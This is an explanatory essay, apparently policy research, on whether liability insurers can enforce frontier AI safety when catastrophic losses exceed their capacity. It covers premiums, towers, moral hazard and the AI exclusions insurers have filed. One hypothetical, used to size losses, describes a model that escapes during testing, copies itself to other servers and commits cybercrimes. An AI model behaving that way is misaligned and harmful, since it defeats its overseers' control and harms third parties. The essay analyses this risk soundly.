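# Insurers as enforcers of AI safety when catastrophic losses are too large to insure

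## How liability insurance works and how insurers can demand safety

Liability insurance is a contract in which an insurer promises to pay the damages that its customer owes to other people. Drivers, surgeons, airlines and nuclear power plant operators buy it. The customer pays a fee and usually accepts some conditions. These conditions interest people who work on AI policy because insurers could use them to do some of the work of a safety regulator. For example, an insurer might require a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to run certain tests or keep certain safeguards before covering it. But an AI accident could cost more than any one insurer, or perhaps all of them together, could pay, and an insurer has little reason to prevent losses that it does not bear.

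### One policy, from application to claim

A company applying for liability insurance answers a long questionnaire about its business and its precautions. The insurer then decides whether to take the risk and at what price, a process called underwriting. Insurers verify some answers at this stage, but checking them all would cost too much. A summary of work by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, published by the Cato Institute, describes a cheaper method. The insurer accepts most answers as true and investigates only the applications of customers who later make a claim. If it finds a serious falsehood that it relied on, it can rescind the policy and pay nothing. An AI developer that exaggerated its testing on the application could therefore lose its cover when it makes a claim.

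The premium is the price of the policy, which the company owes whether or not anything goes wrong. The retention, which works much like a deductible, is the first part of any loss, which the company pays itself. The insurer pays for losses above the retention, up to the policy's limit. Many policies have one limit for each claim and a higher one for the whole policy period, so the payout can depend on what counts as a single claim. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of insurance for frontier developers, gives the example of a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim. If a data breach hits 100,000 of its customers and they file 50 lawsuits, the insurer owes at most $5 million, because all the suits stem from one event. Exclusions remove named kinds of loss from the policy. War and nuclear harm are common exclusions, and nobody can buy cover for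 harm they intend.

A large company usually needs more cover than one insurer will sell, so its broker stacks several policies on top of one another in what the trade calls a tower. Suppose a developer has a retention of $10 million and, above it, three policies with limits of $20 million, $30 million and $30 million. Someone then wins $110 million from it in court. Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer, sued Google for that amount, as Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, recounts. The company blamed false AI-generated search results for $24 million in lost sales in 2024. With the invented tower, a judgment of that size would divide like this:

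| Part of the judgment | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The developer (its retention) |
| Next $20 million | First insurer |
| Next $30 million | Second insurer |
| Next $30 million | Third insurer |
| Last $20 million | The developer again, because the tower has run out |

The developer pays $30 million in all. If it does not have the money, the victim goes without.

Reinsurers sell insurance to insurers. If the third insurer had reinsured half of its policy, it would pay the $30 million and collect $15 million from its reinsurer. Reinsurance lets an insurer offer a higher limit than it safely could alone, though the money still has to come from somebody's capital. Capacity is the total that insurers and their backers are able and willing to pay for a given risk. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that erratic losses strain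 capacity because insurers must hold larger reserves against them.

Most claims end before a court reaches a judgment. The company notifies its insurer, which normally appoints and pays the defence lawyers and negotiates a settlement. According to the Cato Institute summary, the policy's limit often determines the size of that settlement, regardless of what the victim could have won in court. Trout cites some estimates that liability insurers make 90 percent of all payments to people who win compensation for injuries of this kind.

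### Why a company buys cover, and who can make it pay

Premiums have to cover an insurer's running costs and profit as well as its expected claims, so on average policyholders pay in more than they get back. Insurance still makes sense for a small company, because a single lawsuit could bankrupt it. The benefit is less obvious for a large company that could absorb the loss, but Trout explains that such companies often buy insurance for the services that come with it, such as claims handling and advice on preventing accidents. AI companies also need insurance to win customers, because large businesses practically require their AI vendors to have general liability and cyber policies.

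When lenders or the law require insurance, insurers also gain power over what people and businesses can do. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, notes that most people cannot get a mortgage without homeowners' insurance or legally drive without liability cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues more broadly that many American businesses are effectively forbidden from doing anything they cannot insure. That may be true of a mid-sized firm that wants to use a chatbot, but it is much less true of Google or Microsoft, which already insure themselves through captives (subsidiaries that cover only their parent company).

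All of this depends on tort law, which lets people sue those who have injured them and make them pay. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a victim of an AI accident would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, which is hard when there is no settled standard of reasonable care in training a model. Under strict liability, the victim need not prove carelessness. An essay in Noema argues that the law should treat frontier AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities so dangerous that whoever undertakes them is liable for the damage. The case for such a rule is that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable models while, as a post from the Institute for Law & AI observes, third parties with no say in the matter bear most of the risk. Insurance cannot solve this problem without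 liability, because a company that owes nothing for the harm it does has little to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) make this point in response to the draft's suggestion that insurance could be enough by itself.

### The claim that insurers regulate

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the best-known case for insurers as enforcers, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that private insurers already set and enforce safety standards in many industries, and sometimes do it better than governments.

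Their explanation is the insurer's self-interest. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps more of it if fewer accidents happen. When competing for customers, an insurer that knows a cheap way to prevent accidents can require it and win business from rivals by charging less. Insurers also see claims from many companies, so they may know better than any single customer which precautions work. And because they lose money when they misprice a risk, they have a financial reason to judge risks accurately that a government agency lacks.

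Insurers' main tool for demanding safety is the risk-based premium. An insurer can charge a factory more for lacking a given safety device and let the factory decide whether to install it, whereas a government rule typically requires the device. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare the premium to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others, because it makes the customer pay now for a lawsuit that might come years later. Deductibles complement premiums by leaving the customer to pay part of each loss.

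Premiums encourage safety only if the insurer knows what its customer is doing, so insurers inspect their customers. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill handles its waste. Carrier Management (2016), a trade publication, reported on Professor Rappaport's study of police liability insurance, which drew on 29 interviews with people in the business. One insurer told him that it had sent people incognito to bars where police officers drank, to learn about the local police culture.

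Insurers can also make a precaution a condition of cover, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), or refuse to cover a customer. Refusal promotes safety only if careful developers can still get cover, because careless ones then have a reason to improve. When an insurer excludes AI from all its policies, which CSIS describes as regulating by withdrawal, becoming more careful does not help a developer get cover from that insurer.

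Some of what insurers do also protects people they don't insure. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. No individual driver would have paid for that research, since almost all the benefit would have gone to other people. A few insurers that together held most of the market could share the cost and recover it through lower claims. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff (2012) identify seven kinds of regulatory activity by liability insurers, including research and dealings with public regulators as well as pricing and underwriting.

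### Moral hazard and the sceptics

Economists have long expected insurance to make policyholders less careful, because they have less incentive to prevent a loss when someone else pays for it. This effect, called moral hazard, can be strong.

Suppose the developer with the tower described above has a 10 percent chance each year of a $100 million accident, and a monitoring system that costs $3 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the system would save the developer an average of $5 million a year (5 percent of $100 million), so the developer would buy it. With the tower in place, the insurers would pay $80 million of the accident and the developer only $20 million. The system would then save the developer an average of $1 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

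Now suppose the insurers can check whether the system is running and, if it is, cut the premium by $4 million, the amount the system saves them. The system again saves the developer $5 million, so the developer buys it. Risk-based pricing has worked as Ben-Shahar and Logue say it should.

But undoing the moral hazard that insurance creates only brings the developer back to where it stood without insurance. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two insurance-law scholars, made this their main objection in 2022 to what they named the "regulation thesis". They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but they don't count this as making anyone safer, because insurance caused the moral hazard. Trout reports that they also dismiss deductibles as simply the absence of insurance for part of the loss, but answers that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size. That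 seems right, but it does not answer the larger objection.

Insurers might never offer the $4 million discount. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that cyber insurers have relied on questionnaires that often miss how a company has set up its defences. Because these insurers can't tell good security from bad, they mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so a customer that spends more on security saves little on premiums. An insurer that asked harder questions would risk losing business to one that did not.

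A liability insurer pays what its customer owes, so it can save money by limiting the customer's legal liability without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how insurers bring in lawyers soon after a cyberattack to keep the investigation's findings out of later lawsuits. Those lawyers sometimes discourage anyone from recording which safeguards were in place, so nobody learns which ones failed. Trout, who generally defends regulation by insurance, calls this kind of legal manoeuvring the most severe way such regulation can fail.

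*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) suggests that insurers as a group profit from a dangerous world because danger increases demand for insurance. For example, cyber insurers help fund further attacks when they pay ransoms. I would not rely on this argument for very rare disasters, where one event could wipe out many years of premiums.

### Trout's test

Whether insurance makes anyone safer depends on what would have happened without it. Trout takes as his baseline a company that faces lawsuits and has no insurance. Cover adds some harm through moral hazard, and the insurer's pricing, inspections and research take some away. Insurance reduces harm only if the second amount is larger than the first, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. (He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance business, though it did not fund the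 research.)

Insurers can therefore make a company safer only if it was taking too little care to begin with. Suppose the developer's founders think the yearly chance of the $100 million accident is 2 percent, when it is really 10 percent. They think the monitoring system would save them $1 million a year, so without insurance they would never buy it. Insurers who know the true odds offer a $4 million discount for using the system. That persuades the founders to buy it, and the developer ends up safer than it would have been uninsured. But founders who think the chance is only 2 percent will also think the insurance is overpriced, which is one reason Trout expects that the law would have to require it.

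Besides overconfidence, he gives several other reasons for thinking that frontier developers take too little care. They are racing one another for a market, and each would pay in full for safety research that its rivals could then use. Some may also be judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay the damages a court could order.

Much of the evidence for regulation by insurance looks weaker against this baseline. The economics paper *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* used fourteen years of data on underground fuel tanks and found that switching from a state programme that paid for cleanups to private insurance cut costly leaks by more than 20 percent. This is good evidence that pricing risk reduces it more than not pricing it, but the tanks had financial cover both before and after the switch, so the study does not compare cover with no cover. A study of American drivers in Trout's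 review has the same limitation. It found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer than when they were insured but unmonitored. Trout also cites a study of car insurance uptake that found strong evidence of moral hazard, and research on environmental risks in which compulsory insurance did improve outcomes. He does not estimate the size of the two effects for AI, so policymakers can learn from his test what to look for, but not which effect is larger.

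He expects insurers to help most with rare accidents that cost more than $100 million and harm people who were never the developer's customers. His example is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Customers can punish a developer for a bad product by leaving, but they have less influence over accidents like this. An insurer with a large sum at stake can't wait for years of claims to estimate the odds, so it has reason to investigate the risk beforehand.

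That reasoning holds only if the insurer has a large sum at stake. If the developer's accident cost $10 billion instead of $100 million, the three insurers in the example would still pay $80 million between them. Such rare and very large losses are called the tail. What happens to the discounts, inspections and conditions of cover when the worst losses exceed every limit?

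## Comparing possible AI losses with what insurers can pay

An AI developer's liability insurer pays only what the developer legally owes, only if the policy covers that kind of claim, and only up to the policy's limit. An accident can therefore cost insurers very little even when it is ruinous for its victims.

### From damage to payout

To set an accident against capacity, begin with the damage in dollars, counting destroyed property, lost income, medical bills and deaths. Next, estimate the share that the developer would have to pay, either because a court orders it to or because it settles. Then estimate how much of that debt its policies cover. Finally, subtract the retention and compare what remains with the combined limit of the tower. If D is the damage, a the share the developer owes, b the share of that debt its policies cover, R the retention and L the combined limit, then

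insurers pay the smaller of (D × a × b − R) and L,

and the developer has to find the rest of D × a itself. (If D × a × b is less than the retention, insurers pay nothing.)

The share of the loss a developer owes is the hardest of these to estimate. A developer that took reasonable care could owe nothing under negligence but nearly the whole loss under strict liability. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 US law, mostly frees websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics doubts that it will protect AI companies as well, because their models help create the content, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Hindustan Times' republication of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Developers also take on liability by contract. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed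 uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

When insurers must pay only a small share of a disaster's losses, the disaster looks affordable only because victims go uncompensated for the rest. If a legislature replaced negligence with strict liability, an accident that insurers could easily have covered could leave them owing far more than they can pay.

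The share of a loss that insurance covers can be uncertain even after the amount of the loss is known. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Sellers reports that its insurance did not cover the full amount. According to EconoFact, it is unclear how much of the money came directly from the company.

### What insurers sell

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal. A large developer can get more cover by stacking policies. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The company was also considering setting aside some of its investors' money for lawsuits. The story gives little information about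 Anthropic's cover, but the company was using its own money towards a copyright settlement, which suggests that its policies had either run out or did not fully apply.

Insurers write much larger policies for risks they understand better. The largest single policies are in the low billions of dollars, and Trout estimates that one company could obtain at most about $20 billion in coverage.

| Measure of capacity | Amount | Date |
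|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's policy for AI errors | Up to $50 million | October 2026 |
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks | About $300 million | October 2025 |
| Largest single policies for any risk | Low billions | 2025 |
| Trout's ceiling for one company | About $20 billion | 2025 |
| Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers | About $1.1 trillion | 2023 |

Nobody sells $20 billion of cover for AI today. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Although he sells AI insurance, an insurer gains little by exaggerating the shortage. Nick Studer, who heads the brokerage arm of Marsh, also said there was too little capacity for every kind of risk the AI boom is creating, but that this was changing.

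The same Hindustan Times article cites specialist AI insurers who believe the biggest developers are building up liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The article does not explain how they reached this estimate, and the range is too wide to design a requirement around. The brokers make a more useful observation, that developers have ordinary general liability and cyber policies but are growing so fast that claims could exceed their limits.

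National Law Review compares AI with cyber risk, for which insurers first paid claims under policies that never mentioned it, then wrote exclusions, and eventually built a separate market. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that capacity for AI risk could grow to towers of cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers share incident data, standards and models of catastrophe. It also warns that the industry's usual approach of selling small limits and raising them as claims data accumulate will not work for a technology that changes faster than the data come in. Trout's employer would profit from such a market, so the date is probably optimistic. An insurance requirement written now should assume that a developer can buy hundreds of millions of dollars of AI cover, and should provide for raising that amount later.

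### Why the industry's $1.1 trillion is not for sale

An insurer's surplus is what it would have left after paying every claim it already expects. The American industry's surplus has to cover worse-than-expected claims on every home, car, factory and hospital policy in the country. It looks large enough for almost any single accident, but a hurricane could strike in the same year as an AI accident.

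The money also belongs to many separate companies. If one sells a developer a policy and cannot pay the full claim, the others do not owe the difference, apart from limited contributions to state guarantee funds. A company that mostly insures family cars may not want to cover a frontier developer at any price.

Even a willing insurer will risk only a small part of its surplus on one customer. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion of surplus sells a developer a $5 billion policy. A single disaster could destroy half of the money that protects all its other customers, and regulators and rating agencies would object long before that. If every insurer in the country risked 2 percent of its surplus on the same developer, the total would be $22 billion, slightly more than Trout's ceiling. Insurers would have to commit the same amount again for each of the developer's rivals.

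Reinsurers worldwide hold several hundred billion dollars of capital, but the same limits apply to them. Some of that capital also belongs to insurers, because a few large groups sell both insurance and reinsurance.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, as part of its application to sell shares to the public. In the filing, it warns prospective shareholders that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review reports that Anthropic also says it may be unable to buy some kinds of AI liability cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

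The warning is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies describe every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that such long lists are common. The warning also contains no estimate of the harm or of how much the insurance industry could pay. Still, Anthropic knows more about its models than any insurer does, and it has told investors that they may have to bear losses that no insurer will cover.

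Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the filing. The total of $131.7 billion is more than six times Trout's ceiling. If an accident caused a few billion dollars in losses, Anthropic could pay victims from its own funds, and insurance would matter more for the insurer's inspections than for its money. But the company has not reserved that cash for victims. It has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. A younger developer would have the same kind of bills and much less cash.

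### One faulty model, thousands of claims

Insurers cover not only an AI developer but also the businesses that use its models, so a single fault could produce claims on thousands of policies at once, which the industry calls accumulation risk. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could handle one $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims that all came from one AI provider's error (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*).

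If each of those claims were for $400 million, 1,000 of them would cost $400 billion, more than a third of the American industry's surplus. But most claims would be far smaller. At $4 million each, 1,000 would cost $4 billion and 10,000 would cost $40 billion, so whether the industry can pay depends on how many customers share the faulty model.

An example shows why losses with a shared cause are so expensive to insure. An insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will almost never see more than 130. It needs $100 million for the average year and another $30 million in reserve. If a quarter of the customers use the same model, and their claims come only when that model fails, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But in one year out of a hundred, those 2,500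 customers all claim together, and the insurer owes at least $2.5 billion.

The insurer must hold that money every year, including years when the model works. If its investors want a 10 percent return on the extra $2.4 billion or so, that will cost the insurer about $240 million a year, more than twice the average claims. Before running costs, each customer's premium would rise from roughly $10,300 to $34,000, even though no customer had become more likely to have an accident.

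The one-quarter share in this example is realistic. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, so the largest of the three must account for over a quarter. Even an insurer that spreads its business across industries and countries can have all its customers relying on the same few models.

A policy limit caps what an insurer pays one customer, but the insurer can still owe far more than any single limit if one fault affects many customers. For example, an insurer that sold $50 million of cover to a developer and $1 million each to 5,000 businesses running the developer's model could owe $5.05 billion for one fault.

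Many insurers do not know how large that sum is. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, meaning that the policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. This exposure grows even when insurers sell no new policies, because existing customers keep adopting AI. Business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300 percent in 2025. Trout and colleagues also compare two surveys. Nearly half of the Lloyd's of London underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in the other said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison does not prove that the underwriters are wrong, but it does suggest that few have checked how well their customers manage AI risk.

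An insurer could ask its customers which models they use, add up the coverage limits for each model and stop selling when the total gets too high. Trout and colleagues recommend this kind of tracking. For now, they also advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the model provider, which would protect insurers but leave customers with the loss.

### Three bands of loss

Capacity should thus be compared with the total that insurers would owe for one accident, under the developer's policies and everyone else's. A total of a few billion dollars or less is within capacity, because insurers already write policies of that size for other risks. A total in the low tens of billions, around Trout's ceiling, strains capacity. Insurers could probably pay it, but many would then raise prices or stop selling cover. Anything much larger is beyond what they can be expected to pay.

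These bands describe the losses the market could cover if insurers chose to. Actual AI insurance towers reach only the hundreds of millions, so a loss can be within the market's capacity and still be mostly uninsured. The shares in the three cases below are invented to show the method, and a real assessment would need evidence for each.

**Within capacity.** Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* lists unauthorised transactions by an AI agent as an example of a severe loss that insurers may cover. Suppose an agent working for a payments company causes $500 million of damage this way before anyone stops it. A court holds the developer responsible for 60 percent, or $300 million. The developer's policies cover $250 million of that but exclude the rest, which consists of refunds and contract penalties. With a $25 million retention and a tower as large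 as OpenAI's, insurers pay $225 million and the developer pays $75 million. With Munich Re's policy alone, the developer would pay $250 million.

The method multiplies guesses together, so small errors in each can produce a large error in the result. If the damage could range from $250 million to $1 billion, the developer's share from 30 to 100 percent, and the covered share from 50 to 100 percent, the insured loss could range from $37.5 million to $1 billion. The top of that range is still within capacity but more than three times OpenAI's tower.

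**Straining capacity.** In this scenario, an attacker uses a flaw in a popular coding model to break into 20,000 companies through a software vendor they share. Each company loses $3 million, for a total of $60 billion. A court holds the model's developer liable for half, or $30 billion. The developer's policies would cover $20 billion of that if it had managed to buy the largest tower of insurance that Trout thinks possible. A quarter of the companies have cyber policies, which pay the half of their losses that the developer does not owe. That adds $7.5 billion and brings the insurers' total to $27.5 billion. The developer pays the remaining $10 billion it owes, and the companies without cyber policies absorb the last $22.5 billion.

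With a tower of only $300 million, insurers would pay $7.8 billion, nearly all of it under the cyber policies, and the developer would owe $29.7 billion from its own funds. Anthropic could pay that from the cash it held in June, but a start-up with a few billion dollars would go bankrupt and leave most of the victims unpaid.

Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage. Suppose it is an AI-assisted attack that shuts down much of the power grid for weeks, and the developer is liable for 80 percent of the damage. Even if no exclusions applied, a $20 billion tower of liability policies would pay only a quarter of the $80 billion the developer owed. The other $60 billion is almost half of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, and the developer would have to find it while its customers were leaving. At the same time, property insurers would be paying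 for burnt-out equipment from the same surplus that backs the liability policies.

Trout and colleagues warn that a $100 billion event could end up costing the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They point to the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks, when the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Liability insurers would pay very little of that wider loss, because courts rarely compensate third parties who lose only income.

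For worse accidents, the comparison is almost pointless. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million or more when they weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. At $10 million per life, a pandemic that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, about nine times the American insurance industry's entire surplus. Bloomberg Law likewise suggests that insurance may hardly matter for harm on the scale of a civilisation.

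The grid calculation also assumed, in the victims' favor, that the policies would pay at all. With billions of dollars at stake, an insurer would read its exclusions closely, and the war exclusion might let it refuse the claim if a foreign state had ordered the attack.

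## Reading what existing policies cover and exclude

Insurers wrote most of today's business policies before they had thought much about AI. General liability policies cover "occurrences" and directors' policies cover "wrongful acts". National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that terms this broad cover new risks until an insurer excludes them. Aon finds that this "silent cover" is widespread.

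Whether a policy covers a particular AI loss depends first on the insuring agreement, the passage in which the insurer promises to pay for certain kinds of loss. Definitions and exclusions can narrow that cover, and exceptions to the exclusions can restore it. The policy may also have a sublimit, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million tower of cyber cover that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Comparing the policy with last year's version can show whether cover was lost at renewal. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, warns that insurers can narrow AI cover by rewording a definition, even without adding an AI exclusion.

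### Which policy answers for which harm

A large technology company usually holds at least four kinds of policy that could pay for an AI accident.

| Policy | What it covers | AI harms it might answer for | Common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation | A robot injures a visitor, or a chatbot defames someone | Purely financial losses and professional services |
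| Technology errors and omissions | Claims that a product or service failed a customer | A faulty model costs a customer money | Harm to people the company was not working for |
| Cyber | Security failures and data breaches, including the company's own costs | An attacker steals data through an AI system | Bad output with no breach |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims that the company's leaders misled investors or neglected their duties | Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about a model | Injuries and damaged property |

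The type of legal claim, rather than the technology, usually determines which policy applies. Suppose a model that helps run a chemical plant makes a mistake. If a tank explodes and injures the neighbours, their bodily injury claim falls under the developer's general liability policy. If the plant only loses a week's production, its owner's claim for a failed product falls under the developer's errors and omissions policy. If shareholders then sue the developer's directors for calling the model safe, that claim falls under a third policy, possibly from another insurer with its own exclusions.

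Some harms fit none of these policies well. National Law Review describes an AI scribe that invents a note about a patient, who then dies after a wrong diagnosis. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, the claim is ordinary malpractice. But if the software turned the note straight into a prescription, the doctor's insurer could argue that nobody performed a professional service. The general liability insurer could refuse the same claim because its policy excludes professional services.

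A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, checks 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of corporate insurance, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count can exaggerate the gaps in coverage, because a company needs only one policy to pay for each loss, and many of the combinations would be uncovered even if AI weren't involved. For example, an employment policy isn't meant to pay for a factory fire. Counting the risks that no policy covers at all would be more useful.

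### The Verisk forms

Verisk owns the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard policy forms that much of the American insurance industry uses. Verisk now offers three optional exclusions for generative AI, with a January 2026 edition date. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, describes them as follows.

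| Form | Policy it amends | What it removes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, with text, images, audio, video and code as examples. Chatbots and coding models clearly fall within this definition. A model that only flags suspicious payments is a harder case, because a flag might count as a response. AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, usually act by writing commands, so the definition probably includes them too. Verisk is nonetheless considering separate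 optional exclusions for agentic AI, according to Hindustan Times.

CG 40 47, which excludes generative AI, would leave a shop with most of its general liability cover, because most of its risks, such as customers slipping on the floor, don't involve AI. A frontier developer sells little except generative AI, so the exclusion would remove nearly all the general liability cover that matters for AI safety, without changing the policy's stated limit.

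The words "arising out of" also broaden what these forms exclude. PLUS (2026), an association for the professional liability trade, explains the phrase using the older bodily injury exclusion in directors' policies. Some policies exclude claims "for" bodily injury, while others exclude claims "based upon or arising out of" it. Suppose a chatbot contributes to several deaths, the developer's share price collapses and shareholders sue its directors. The narrower wording would leave their claim covered because it is for lost money, but the broader wording could exclude it because the loss began with the deaths.

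The same phrase in the Verisk forms could exclude a claim in which AI played only a small part. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the hypothetical example of a structural failure caused partly by a drawing that was prepared with AI and then checked by the project's own staff. The broker warns that the insurer might still refuse to pay.

### Berkley's absolute exclusion

W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has gone much further with an exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It excludes any claim arising out of the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, even if the policyholder never used AI. Because the exclusion includes "alleged" use, it may apply if the person suing only asserts that somebody used AI.

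*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to insurers at Lloyd's of London, gives this wording as an example of an absolute exclusion. It excludes claims over promises made by a customer service chatbot, poor staff training on AI, and a company's failure to notice AI-generated content from someone else. It also excludes claims over statements about AI and any legal requirement to assess, monitor or contain AI risks. If shareholders sued directors for ignoring warnings about a dangerous model, the directors' policy could pay nothing.

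Berkley's definition of AI is also broader than Verisk's. It closely follows the definition in the EU's AI Act, covering any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. But it leaves out the Act's references to autonomy and adapting after deployment. A spam filter or an old credit-scoring program could therefore count as AI.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that the Berkley form excluded 39 of the threats and the Verisk forms only three. The gap is partly due to their method, because they counted only threats that the published Verisk wording directly captures, and they expect it to exclude more in practice.

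Nobody knows how broadly courts will apply either exclusion. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, written for policyholders, points out that courts read exclusions narrowly and expect clear language. An insurer that defines AI broadly enough to include predictive text therefore risks a ruling that its exclusion is ambiguous, which normally means the insurer must pay. A lawyer told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was still no leading case.

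### Filed, approved and in use

American insurers generally have to file a new form with state regulators before using it, but filing does not oblige them to use it. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (Big "I", 2026) calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which an underwriter might apply only to customers who look especially risky.

The most widely quoted count of AI exclusions needs care because sources describe it differently. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, citing a review by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* says the review found 4,078 state-level records through July 31, of which 2,369 were already in force. They included exclusions for umbrella, package, and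 errors and omissions policies as well as general liability.

The 2,369 figure counts records, not filings, insurers or customers, and not all of the records concern general liability. A company that filed one form in forty states would presumably add forty records. "In force" seems to mean that the insurer may now use the form, not that it has attached it to anyone's policy. The count also misses most of the surplus lines market, where insurers cover unusual risks without filing their forms in the ordinary way and where a frontier developer probably buys much of its cover.

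Regulators have rejected few of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages. According to CSIS, The Information found that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests. Insuraviews, which tracks filings, gives an approval rate of only about 41 percent, but it also found that regulators had rejected fewer than 1 percent, so most of the rest were probably still pending. The few rejections mainly concerned vague definitions and overly broad wording.

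Outsiders can learn little about an insurer's plans from a filing, as AIG's statements show. AIG secured the option to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to use it. In October 2026 a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that AIG adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, as many insurers do. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal he did not know how many insurers were using them. Before the forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith of Testudo had predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use them immediately. Gallagher says CG 40 47 has begun to appear on policies, but Bloomberg Law still calls the rollout limited.

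Insurers may add AI exclusions at the top of the tower first. Insuraviews found that about 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions filed by insurers were for umbrella and excess policies, which sit above a company's basic cover. The invented developer described earlier has policies of $20 million, $30 million and $30 million. If only the second and third insurers exclude AI, its $80 million tower provides $20 million of cover for an AI accident.

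Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, objected to AI exclusions in October 2026. In a letter to leading insurers, Nick Studer called them a "backward step" that would lead to uncertainty and disputes, and said Marsh would recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh represents insurance buyers, which helps explain its opposition, and it places enough business for insurers to take the threat seriously. Studer accepted that AI agents and autonomous decisions create some new risks that insurers, brokers and clients would have to manage together.

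### Exclusions older than AI

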